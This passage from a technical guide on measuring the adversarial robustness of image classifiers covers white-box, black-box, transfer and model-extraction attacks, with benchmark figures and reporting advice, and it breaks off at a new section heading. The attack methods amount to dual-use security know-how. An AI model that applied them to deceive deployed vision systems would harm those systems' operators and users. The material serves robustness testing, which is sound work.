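PGD produces a sequence of inputs, and evaluations normally discard all but one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded these sequences to test whether they carry information about robustness. The study used a network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in 10 classes. Durgule trained one version of the network on ordinary images and two others partly on PGD examples (adversarial training), at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Accuracy was measured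 on 10,000 images, using 20 PGD steps of size ε/4 and three restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD examples at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For the paths, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using one random start per image. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't reliably indicate how robust a network is. The evidence is weak, because the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies are also similar, only about two points apart.

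The result on gradient directions is more convincing. Durgule measured how closely each gradient matched the previous one in direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although their accuracies at that budget were again nearly equal. Steady gradients are therefore not a sign of robustness. Durgule tested only one small network on one dataset, and used only PGD attacks.

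Durgule learned more from the step at which each image first failed. Nearly all failures of the ordinary network came right after the first step, while those of the network trained at ε = 0.1 were spread over many steps. Recording this number takes no extra work and helps with the convergence test. If many inputs first fail in the last few steps, the attack probably needs more steps. If almost all failures come early, the computing time is better used for restarts or a different loss. The table also gives a reason to test at more than one ε, since the two adversarially trained networks look almost equally good when tested only at 0.1.

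### The loss function

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big) ,$$

so it shrinks to zero as the classifier becomes certain of the true class. Take logits of 2, 1 and 0 and multiply them by 200. The label stays the same, but the probabilities become 1, 0 and 0 to the precision of a 32-bit number. Every term in the gradient is then exactly zero, its sign is zero as well, and PGD doesn't move. The classifier looks robust although nothing about its decisions has changed.

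Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy. PGD on the cross-entropy hardly lowered its accuracy, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, the same attack became far more effective.

An attack can avoid softmax by using the logits directly. The margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient does not vanish when the classifier is certain, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale:

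$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The symbols $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ stand for the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying these logits by 200, to get 400, 200 and 0, leaves the loss at −0.5. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and turns positive once it is wrong. The targeted version replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator with $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$.

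The formula requires at least three classes, and the targeted version requires four. It therefore doesn't work on Visual Wake Words, which has two. For that dataset, the tester can use the margin loss instead and divide the logits by a constant if they are very large.

The choice of loss often matters more than the step size. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy under attack over 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. With the best fixed-step PGD, average accuracy was 54.8% for the cross-entropy loss, 50.4% for the margin loss and 50.5% for the DLR loss. Their automatic step-size rule lowered these to 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and never more than 5 points lower.

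### Searching for the smallest change

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the network at each step as if it were linear. For every wrong class $k$ it computes the logit gap $f_k = z_k - z_y$ and the gradient of that gap, $w_k$. If the network really were linear, the $L_2$ distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be $|f_k|/\|w_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ with the shortest distance and moves straight to its boundary:

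$$\delta = \frac{|f_l|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$$

DeepFool then repeats the calculation at each new point until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total change by about 2% to move the input past the boundary. On the three-input linear classifier, one step gives the true minimum distance of 0.087. On a deep network the boundary curves, and DeepFool stops at the first wrong label without trying to shorten the change. It is fast, but the distances it finds are often larger than the minimum, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

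The Carlini–Wagner attack spends far more computation on getting close to the minimum. Its $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x+\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh w + 1\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the true class's logit below another class's. $\kappa$ is the margin by which the wrong class's logit should exceed the true class's, and is often 0. The optimiser adjusts $w$ rather than the pixels. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the pixels stay between 0 and 1 without clipping. If $c$ is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest change that worked. Szegedy and colleagues earlier used a similar search over a constant,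 with cross-entropy as the loss. Cinà and colleagues report that most implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack allow 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ by default.

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack against defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant during training. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The network learns larger logits to compensate, so when the defender drops the division after training, softmax saturates and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the logits instead, and they succeeded on every image.

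A fixed-budget attack usually makes better use of computing time when the tester wants accuracy at a single ε, while a minimum-norm attack is more useful for measuring accuracy at many values of ε.

### Keeping the attacked input valid

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attacks clip pixel values to keep them valid. Clipping keeps each value between 0 and 1, but the result can still be a value such as 0.4137, which an 8-bit image cannot store. If the classifier receives image files, the tester should round the attacked image to 8-bit values and classify it again.

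At ε = 8/255, rounding to the nearest level can't exceed the limit, because both the original value and the limit fall on whole levels. At ε = 0.031, which other papers use for nearly the same limit, the largest allowed change is 7.9 levels. Rounding to the nearest level turns a change of 7.9 into 8, which is over the limit, so the tester should round towards the original and accept a change of 7.

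Rounding affects minimum-norm attacks more, because their results lie just across the decision boundary and a tiny shift can undo them. Setting $\kappa$ above 0 leaves some margin for rounding. Rounding alone doesn't prevent attacks, though. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Another common mistake is applying ε to normalised inputs. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and the tester applies ε = 0.031 after the division, the real budget is about two brightness levels rather than eight. Building the normalisation into the model lets the attack measure ε and clip on the original pixel scale.

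### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid having to retune PGD for each classifier. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the user chooses only the norm and ε. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry any input number across its whole permitted range. It also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next one. If $u^{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, Auto-PGD moves to

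$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + 0.75\,(u^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\Big).$$

At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. It does so in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At least 17 of the first 22 steps must have raised the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε at the first checkpoint. A longer run spends more steps exploring with large moves, so its loss rises more slowly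 at first but ends higher. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with misleading gradients, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε acted almost like a random search.

AutoAttack runs these four attacks on each input:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong label, with 100 steps and one start.
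- **Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, with 100 steps for each.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack that aims at the same number of classes, with 100 steps for each. It approximates the boundary between the true class and the target as flat and moves towards it while staying close to the original. Once across, it moves part of the way back and looks for a closer crossing. The input counts as broken only if the final change is within ε.
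- **Square** ignores gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The untargeted form of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Limiting the attack to nine target classes keeps the amount of computation the same regardless of the total number of classes. Square is the fallback for classifiers whose gradients are useless.

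An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The tester can therefore run each attack only on the inputs that survived the previous ones. The combined accuracy is often lower than the best single result, because different attacks succeed on different images. Four CIFAR-10 defences from Croce and Hein's tests, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031, show how much the attacks can disagree:

| Accuracy (%) | Adversarial training | Level-set training | Altered softmax loss | k-winners-take-all |
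|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.3 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Originally reported | 47.0 | 43.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

The gradient attacks gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on the adversarially trained network. On the network with an altered softmax loss, a tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported 89.5% accuracy under attack for a classifier with no robustness. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so small changes in the input can change its output abruptly. FAB failed completely on this network, and Square was the most effective attack.

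AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. These results are from 2020, before AutoAttack became a routine test.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. They warn that Auto-PGD can overestimate robustness with either of its losses when a network's output is discontinuous. On the k-winners-take-all network, ten restarts of Square with 10,000 queries each lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the 18.5% from AutoAttack's combined attacks was far too high. Rounding makes the outputs of quantised classifiers discontinuous too.

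Classifiers that add random numbers also need different settings. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step, use untargeted losses and leave out FAB, because its results lie so close to the boundary that a small random shift undoes them. AutoAttack's fixed choice of four attacks is another limitation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces it with an automatic search for a good combination. According to the paper, the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's best known accuracy alongside its accuracy under AutoAttack, which allows for stronger results from other attacks.

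### Different programs for the same attack

Most testers download an attack from a software library. Cinà and colleagues tested how much the choice of library matters by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image.

They score an attack by how close it comes to the best result that all the attacks achieve together. For each network they plot accuracy against ε and take the area under the curve, up to the budget $\varepsilon_0$ at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero. With clean accuracy $\rho$, an area of $A$ for the attack and $A^*$ for the combination, the score is

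$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, $A$ is 0.045 and $A^*$ is 0.03, the score is 0.045/0.06, or 75%. An attack scores 100% if it finds the smallest known change for every image. The final score is the average over the networks.

In the $L_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, FGSM 62.9% and the Foolbox library's DeepFool 46.8%. Versions of Auto-PGD itself also differed widely:

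| Auto-PGD test | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_1$ (sum of all changes) | original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | original code, 97.5% | ART library, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | AdvLib library, 95.9% | original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | AdvLib library, 97.0% | original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original code. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. So ART's version isn't necessarily wrong, and the gap might be much smaller without a limit on passes. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss, which fits Croce and Hein's findings about the two losses. The scores cover all budgets at once, so a drop from 90.9% to 26% doesn't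 show how much accuracy would change at a particular ε.

A faulty attack implementation can make a network look more robust than it is. Cinà and colleagues ran the TorchAttacks library's $L_\infty$ version of Auto-PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in batches of 128 images, and it made one forward pass and no backward pass. It "succeeded" on 10.1% of the images, which must be the ones the network already mislabelled, while the original code succeeded on all of them once ε was large enough. A tester who missed the fault would have reported an accuracy of 89.9% at any ε. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the TorchAttacks version performed about as well as the original.

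Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that testers should audit an attack's code before relying on it. This means setting the loss and the number of starts explicitly instead of accepting the defaults, and counting the backward passes. It also helps to run a second implementation on a few hundred of the same inputs. An input counts as broken if either implementation breaks it within ε. No attack scored 100% in AttackBench, so even a correct implementation of the best one misses some adversarial examples that other attacks can find.

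## Running black-box attacks

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient needs another source of similar information. Score-based and decision-based attacks query the target, often thousands of times per image. A transfer attack can send the target a single input crafted on a surrogate model, but the surrogate has to resemble the target, and many of these inputs fail.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

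ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, runs the Carlini–Wagner attack with an estimated gradient instead of the true one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise and lower one input number at a time and compare the attack's loss $f$ at the two points:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+h e_i) - f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$, and $h$ is 0.0001. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. The one-sided estimate described earlier takes about half as many, but its error shrinks in proportion to $h$ rather than $h^2$. For a 299 × 299 colour image, one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

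ZOO therefore changes only 128 randomly chosen input numbers at a time, using 256 queries, two per number, to estimate how each affects the loss. For large images, it first searches for a coarse change of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, which reduces the search from 268,203 numbers to 3,072. If progress stalls, it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

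The Carlini–Wagner loss uses logits, but many services return only probabilities, so ZOO takes their logarithms. Softmax divides every $e^{z_i}$ by the same sum, so $\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$, and the attacker recovers the differences between logits exactly. This fails if the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, because a tiny change to the input then usually doesn't change them. Rounding the input causes a similar problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step $h$ of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a brightness level, so a service that accepts only 8-bit image files would receive the same picture twice. The attacker would have to use steps of at least one level.

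### Random search in the Square attack

Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, doesn't estimate slopes at all. In the $L_\infty$ version by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, the search runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. Shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel. Set the change everywhere inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
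3. Query the target. Keep the new square if it reduced the true class's lead over the best wrong class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Every pixel is always changed by the full budget, except those near black or white. The only parameter to set is the size of the initial square, normally 5% of the image's area. This square is 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image and 7 pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide in the larger image and 1 pixel wide in the smaller one.

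Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which pass small square filters over the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels across the image with independent signs. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

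Square Attack was tested against three undefended networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and up to 10,000 queries per image. It failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On ResNet-50, Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, failed on 1.4% and needed 727 queries on average. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes it starts with were enough to fool the network on at least half the images.

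### Attacks that see only the label

Decision-based attacks start from a mislabelled input, which can be random noise or a photograph of something else. They differ in how they bring that input closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a random walk to move a misclassified input towards the original. Each step moves the input in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly closer. The attack keeps the step only if the label is still wrong, and it adjusts its step sizes according to how often steps succeed. The method is simple but wastes queries, because a failed step gives little information about where to go next.

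HopSkipJump (2019), by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, uses the labels more systematically. It begins with a binary search along the straight line between the mislabelled input and the original. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

From the boundary point $x_b$, the attack then queries $B$ points a short distance $r$ away in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, and averages the directions:

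$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \phi(x_b + r u_k)\, u_k$$

The answer $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. Each direction is weighted by $\phi$, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. HopSkipJump moves along $\hat v$, deeper into the wrong class, and then runs another binary search towards the original. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the previous one.

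GeoDA (2020), by Ali Rahmati and colleagues, estimates the same direction but assumes the boundary is almost flat nearby. It then searches from the original image along $\hat v$ until the label changes.

The three-input classifier from earlier, with margin $2a - b + 0.5c$, shows how the estimated direction reduces the distance. Suppose the original is (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and the search starts from (0.4, 1, 0.2), which the classifier mislabels. Binary search finds the boundary at (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), a distance of 0.2 from the original. With enough random probes there, the estimate approaches the direction of (−2, 1, −0.5). Moving from the original in that direction reaches the boundary after 0.087, the smallest possible $L_2$ distance. In a deep network the boundary curves, so the attack has to repeat the procedure.

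HopSkipJump normally uses 100 queries to estimate the gradient direction in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, because the estimate has to become more precise as the adversarial example gets closer to the original input. A budget of 10,000 queries lasts for about 25 rounds. ZOO needs more than 10,000 queries to estimate two full gradients on a CIFAR-10 image.

Attacks that need only a model's outputs also run unchanged on integer networks. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto ran Square, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA directly on their 8-bit and 16-bit classifiers. For the gradient attacks, they used the full-precision versions of these classifiers as surrogates.

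### Counting queries

Let $q_i$ be the number of queries after which the attack first finds an adversarial example within ε for input $i$. It is 0 if the classifier gets the input wrong from the start, and infinite if the attack never succeeds. Accuracy after $Q$ queries is then

$$A_Q(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,q_i > Q\,] .$$

If five images have $q$ values of 0, 1, 30, 400 and infinity, accuracy is 80% before the attack, 60% after 10 queries, 40% after 100, and 20% after both 1,000 and 10,000. The three successful attacks average 144 queries, but counting the failed attack as 10,000 queries raises the average to 2,608.

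Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count can reverse a comparison between attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square with SimBA-DCT on Inception-v3, with an $L_2$ budget of 5. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries per success and Square averaged 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on only 7.1%, so Square's average included many difficult images that SimBA-DCT never solved. On images where Square, SimBA-DCT and Bandits all succeeded, Square needed 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages over all images are about 1,730 for Square and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT.

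A tester can avoid such problems with a few rules:

- Set the query limit before the first run, and count restarts towards it. Fifty restarts of 20,000 queries make a budget of a million.
- Plot $A_Q$ against $Q$ on a logarithmic scale, and give the values at fixed points such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.
- Run the attack separately for each budget if its settings depend on the limit. Square shrinks its squares more slowly when it expects 10,000 queries, so stopping that run at 1,000 may understate what an attacker with 1,000 queries can do.
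- Give the median number of queries over all attacked inputs, including failures. If more than half the attacks fail, the median is simply "above the limit".
- For decision-based attacks, record the smallest distance found so far after each query. Report the median distance in a stated norm, as well as the accuracy at ε.

A decision-based attack starts from an input that is already mislabelled, so its success rate is meaningless without a distance limit, ε. The attack succeeds at a given ε only once the mislabelled input's distance from the original falls below ε. If the tester can't find a mislabelled starting point for an image, that image counts as a failed attack and stays in the total.

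### A benchmark of query attacks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of query attacks. It covers 16 score-based and 13 decision-based attacks, each in targeted and untargeted form and in two norms. The targets are six CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight ImageNet classifiers, five of them adversarially trained. The tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. For each attack, *BlackboxBench* reports the success rate and the average and median number of queries. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they have the same bias that affected SimBA-DCT.

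The budget ε strongly affects success rates. In the score-based tests at ε = 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, an early gradient-estimation method, which reached 79%. Success rates hardly distinguish the attacks at such a large ε, so a ranking would have to rely on query counts.

The best score-based attack, MCG, and the best decision-based attack, CISA, also use a surrogate. They take gradient information from the surrogate and correct it with the target's outputs. Square was the best of the score-based attacks that rely on random search alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that these query counts leave out the computing needed to train a surrogate, which is especially high for ImageNet. This matters less when suitable models are free to download, but a report should still list the surrogate among the attacker's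 resources.

Defences can raise the number of queries an attack needs, lower its success rate, or both. Zheng and colleagues found that adding random noise mostly slowed attacks, with little or no drop in their success rate. Adversarial training cut the success rate but hardly changed the number of queries. On an accuracy–query curve, added noise would mainly move the drop in accuracy to the right, while adversarial training would leave accuracy higher at the end. The choice of attack mattered at least as much as the defence. In targeted tests, OPT and Sign-OPT, which estimate gradients from labels, often failed on every image, while SFA and RayS, which use random search, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence in those tests.

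Zheng and colleagues also drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, and the results barely changed. But results for individual images within a class varied widely. Some images resisted nearly every attack or needed very many queries, and the ones they examined lay far from the decision boundary. A few dozen hand-picked images are therefore not enough for a comparison.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

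Two classifiers trained for the same task tend to respond to similar features, so a change that harms one often harms the other. In the rounded version of the three-input classifier, all the weights kept their signs, so the worst $L_\infty$ change is the same as for the original. The attack still failed because the rounded version started with a larger margin. A transfer attack can therefore fail because it changes the input in the wrong direction or by too little.

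Zheng and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer best between similar architectures, using 12 ImageNet models from four families. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. Attacks transferred fairly well within each family, but the pattern across families was less clear. Transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin was high despite their different architectures.

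A better predictor of transfer was how similar the two models' adversarial changes were for the same images. This helps in choosing a surrogate but doesn't explain why the changes are similar. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between normally and adversarially trained models, which rely on different spatial frequencies in the image. A tester who attacks an adversarially trained target should therefore include an adversarially trained surrogate.

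### Making attacks transfer better

The strongest attack on the surrogate isn't necessarily the one that transfers best. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the untargeted ones normally took ten steps. The targets included three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Their success rate counts every wrong label, so subtracting it from 100% gives top-1 accuracy under attack:

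| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 50.8% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 0.4% | 63.5% | 82.3% | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 0.1% | 42.1% | 62.6% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 1.3% | 29.0% | 42.9% | 72.5% | 54.7% |
| OPS | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 3.7% |

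Taking ten steps instead of one nearly eliminated accuracy on ResNet-50 but made the attack weaker on all the other models. The extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Momentum counteracts this by carrying earlier gradients forward:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

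The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that recur across steps build up, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. Random resizing similarly favors changes that work on many versions of the image, which depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities. OPS goes further by combining many image transformations with random changes.

The tester needs to choose the number of steps differently than in a white-box attack. Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks transferred best after ten steps and got worse with more, while most other transfer attacks levelled off at around 50. It is better to choose the number by testing transfer to a third model, separate from the surrogate and the target, because the surrogate's loss may keep rising as transfer gets worse.

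ViT's accuracy under these attacks ranges from 92.5% to 9.4%, even though the classifier, surrogate and ε are the same. "Accuracy under a transfer attack from ResNet-50" is therefore not a sufficient description. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods transferred less well than older ones that their inventors had apparently not compared them with. Many of the strongest methods compute gradients on many copies of each image, so Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation an attack takes.

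### Choosing or training the surrogate

An ensemble attack uses several surrogates, for example by averaging their logits and following the gradient of the combined loss. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack fooled the four transformers on an average of 22.8% of images when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 in a basic ensemble raised this to 54.4%. The benchmark's overall average for this ensemble is 66.8%, but that includes the four surrogates, which it fooled almost every time. The average without the surrogates is 52.2%.

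Against an adversarially trained target, ten-step FGSM examples generated on ResNet-50 appeared to succeed on 39.7% of images, and adding momentum raised this only to 40.6%. These rates include images that the network mislabels without any attack, so most of the "successes" are probably ordinary errors. The network's clean accuracy should be reported beside these rates to show whether this is so.

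An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one from the target's answers, which is known as model extraction. Chen and colleagues describe the general idea, and a typical version has these steps:

1. Collect images of the kind the target is meant to classify.
2. Query the target with each image and store its label or scores.
3. Train a model to give the same answers.
4. Use the new model's gradients to create inputs that would change its output, query the target with those too, and train again.
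5. Attack the finished surrogate with a white-box method and send the results to the target.

If the attacker starts with 150 images and doubles the collection in each round, training the substitute model takes 9,600 queries after six rounds. The attacker makes these queries only once, so over 1,000 attacked images they average about ten per image, while ZOO and Square need new queries for every image. A report should therefore give the training queries separately from the queries per attacked image. Chen and colleagues noted in 2017 that one substitute-model attack had worked only on small networks for handwritten digits and was hard to scale to ImageNet.

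The best surrogate is the target model itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your Boundaries* that an attacker can extract a model from one phone and use it to attack every other phone with the same app.

A report on a transfer attack should include the following:

- The surrogate's architecture, training data and exact weights. The widely used torchvision library offers more than one set of weights for ResNet-50, and Wang and colleagues note that the newer ones are more robust.
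- Whether the surrogate and target share training data, which usually favours the attacker.
- The loss, the number of steps and any image transformations.
- How many candidates the attacker sends to the target per image. If any one of ten candidates may succeed, the attack uses up to ten queries.
- The accuracy on saved image files. A lossless format such as PNG preserves 8-bit pixel values, while JPEG compression can push the change beyond ε.

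### Transfer to current vision models

The four transformers in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues date from 2020 and 2021. OPS left all four with less than 10% accuracy, so moving from convolutional networks to transformers doesn't stop the strongest transfer attacks. The benchmark doesn't cover newer image classifiers, such as those built on models trained jointly on pictures and text. Its ε of 16/255 is twice the usual limit for small colour images, and accuracies at 8/255 would be higher.

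Targeted attacks remain much harder to transfer. An early method that raises the logit of the chosen class worked on 2.4% of images against ViT. The best method Wang and colleagues tested there, L2T, learns which image transformations to combine. It worked on 41.5% of images against ViT and 84.3% against Swin, but only 0.2% against the adversarially trained network.

Some recent work drops the limit on the size of the change. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to add a second, less prominent object to a picture, then alter the whole image so that a classifier returns a chosen label. They report better transfer between models, especially when the added object resembles the chosen class. In one version the object belongs to that class, so the chosen label isn't clearly wrong, as with "truck" for a picture of a large dog and a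 small truck. These success rates also can't be compared with those in the table, because the attack has no ε.

### Comparing black-box and white-box accuracy

PGD with 100 steps uses 100 exact gradients. Estimating 100 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image with ZOO's formula would take 614,400 queries. Square needs far fewer queries on ordinary networks, but it can still be much weaker than white-box attacks on robust ones. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, Square alone left accuracy nine points higher than the full AutoAttack did. The difference comes from the attacks, since the classifier, images and ε were the same.

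With a large enough query budget, a black-box attack can reduce accuracy more than a white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square on two adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, with up to a million queries per image. Accuracy under Square was 92.58% on one network, below the 93.33% under the best white-box attack at the time, and 88.25% on the other, slightly above the white-box result of 88.13%. Accuracy that is clearly lower under a black-box attack than under a white-box attack is also a common warning sign of masked gradients.

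The gap between white-box and black-box accuracy is usually widest for transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 12 ImageNet models, including ViT and Swin models, withstood a white-box attack. Yet Wang and colleagues found that ViT kept 92.5% accuracy under ten-step FGSM from ResNet-50. A paper that reported only this figure as "black-box accuracy" would make an undefended classifier look more robust than any adversarially trained one. Reporting it as "92.5% at ε = 16/255, ten-step FGSM built on ResNet-50, one attempt per image" would avoid misleading the reader.

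## Checking that an attack has not failed

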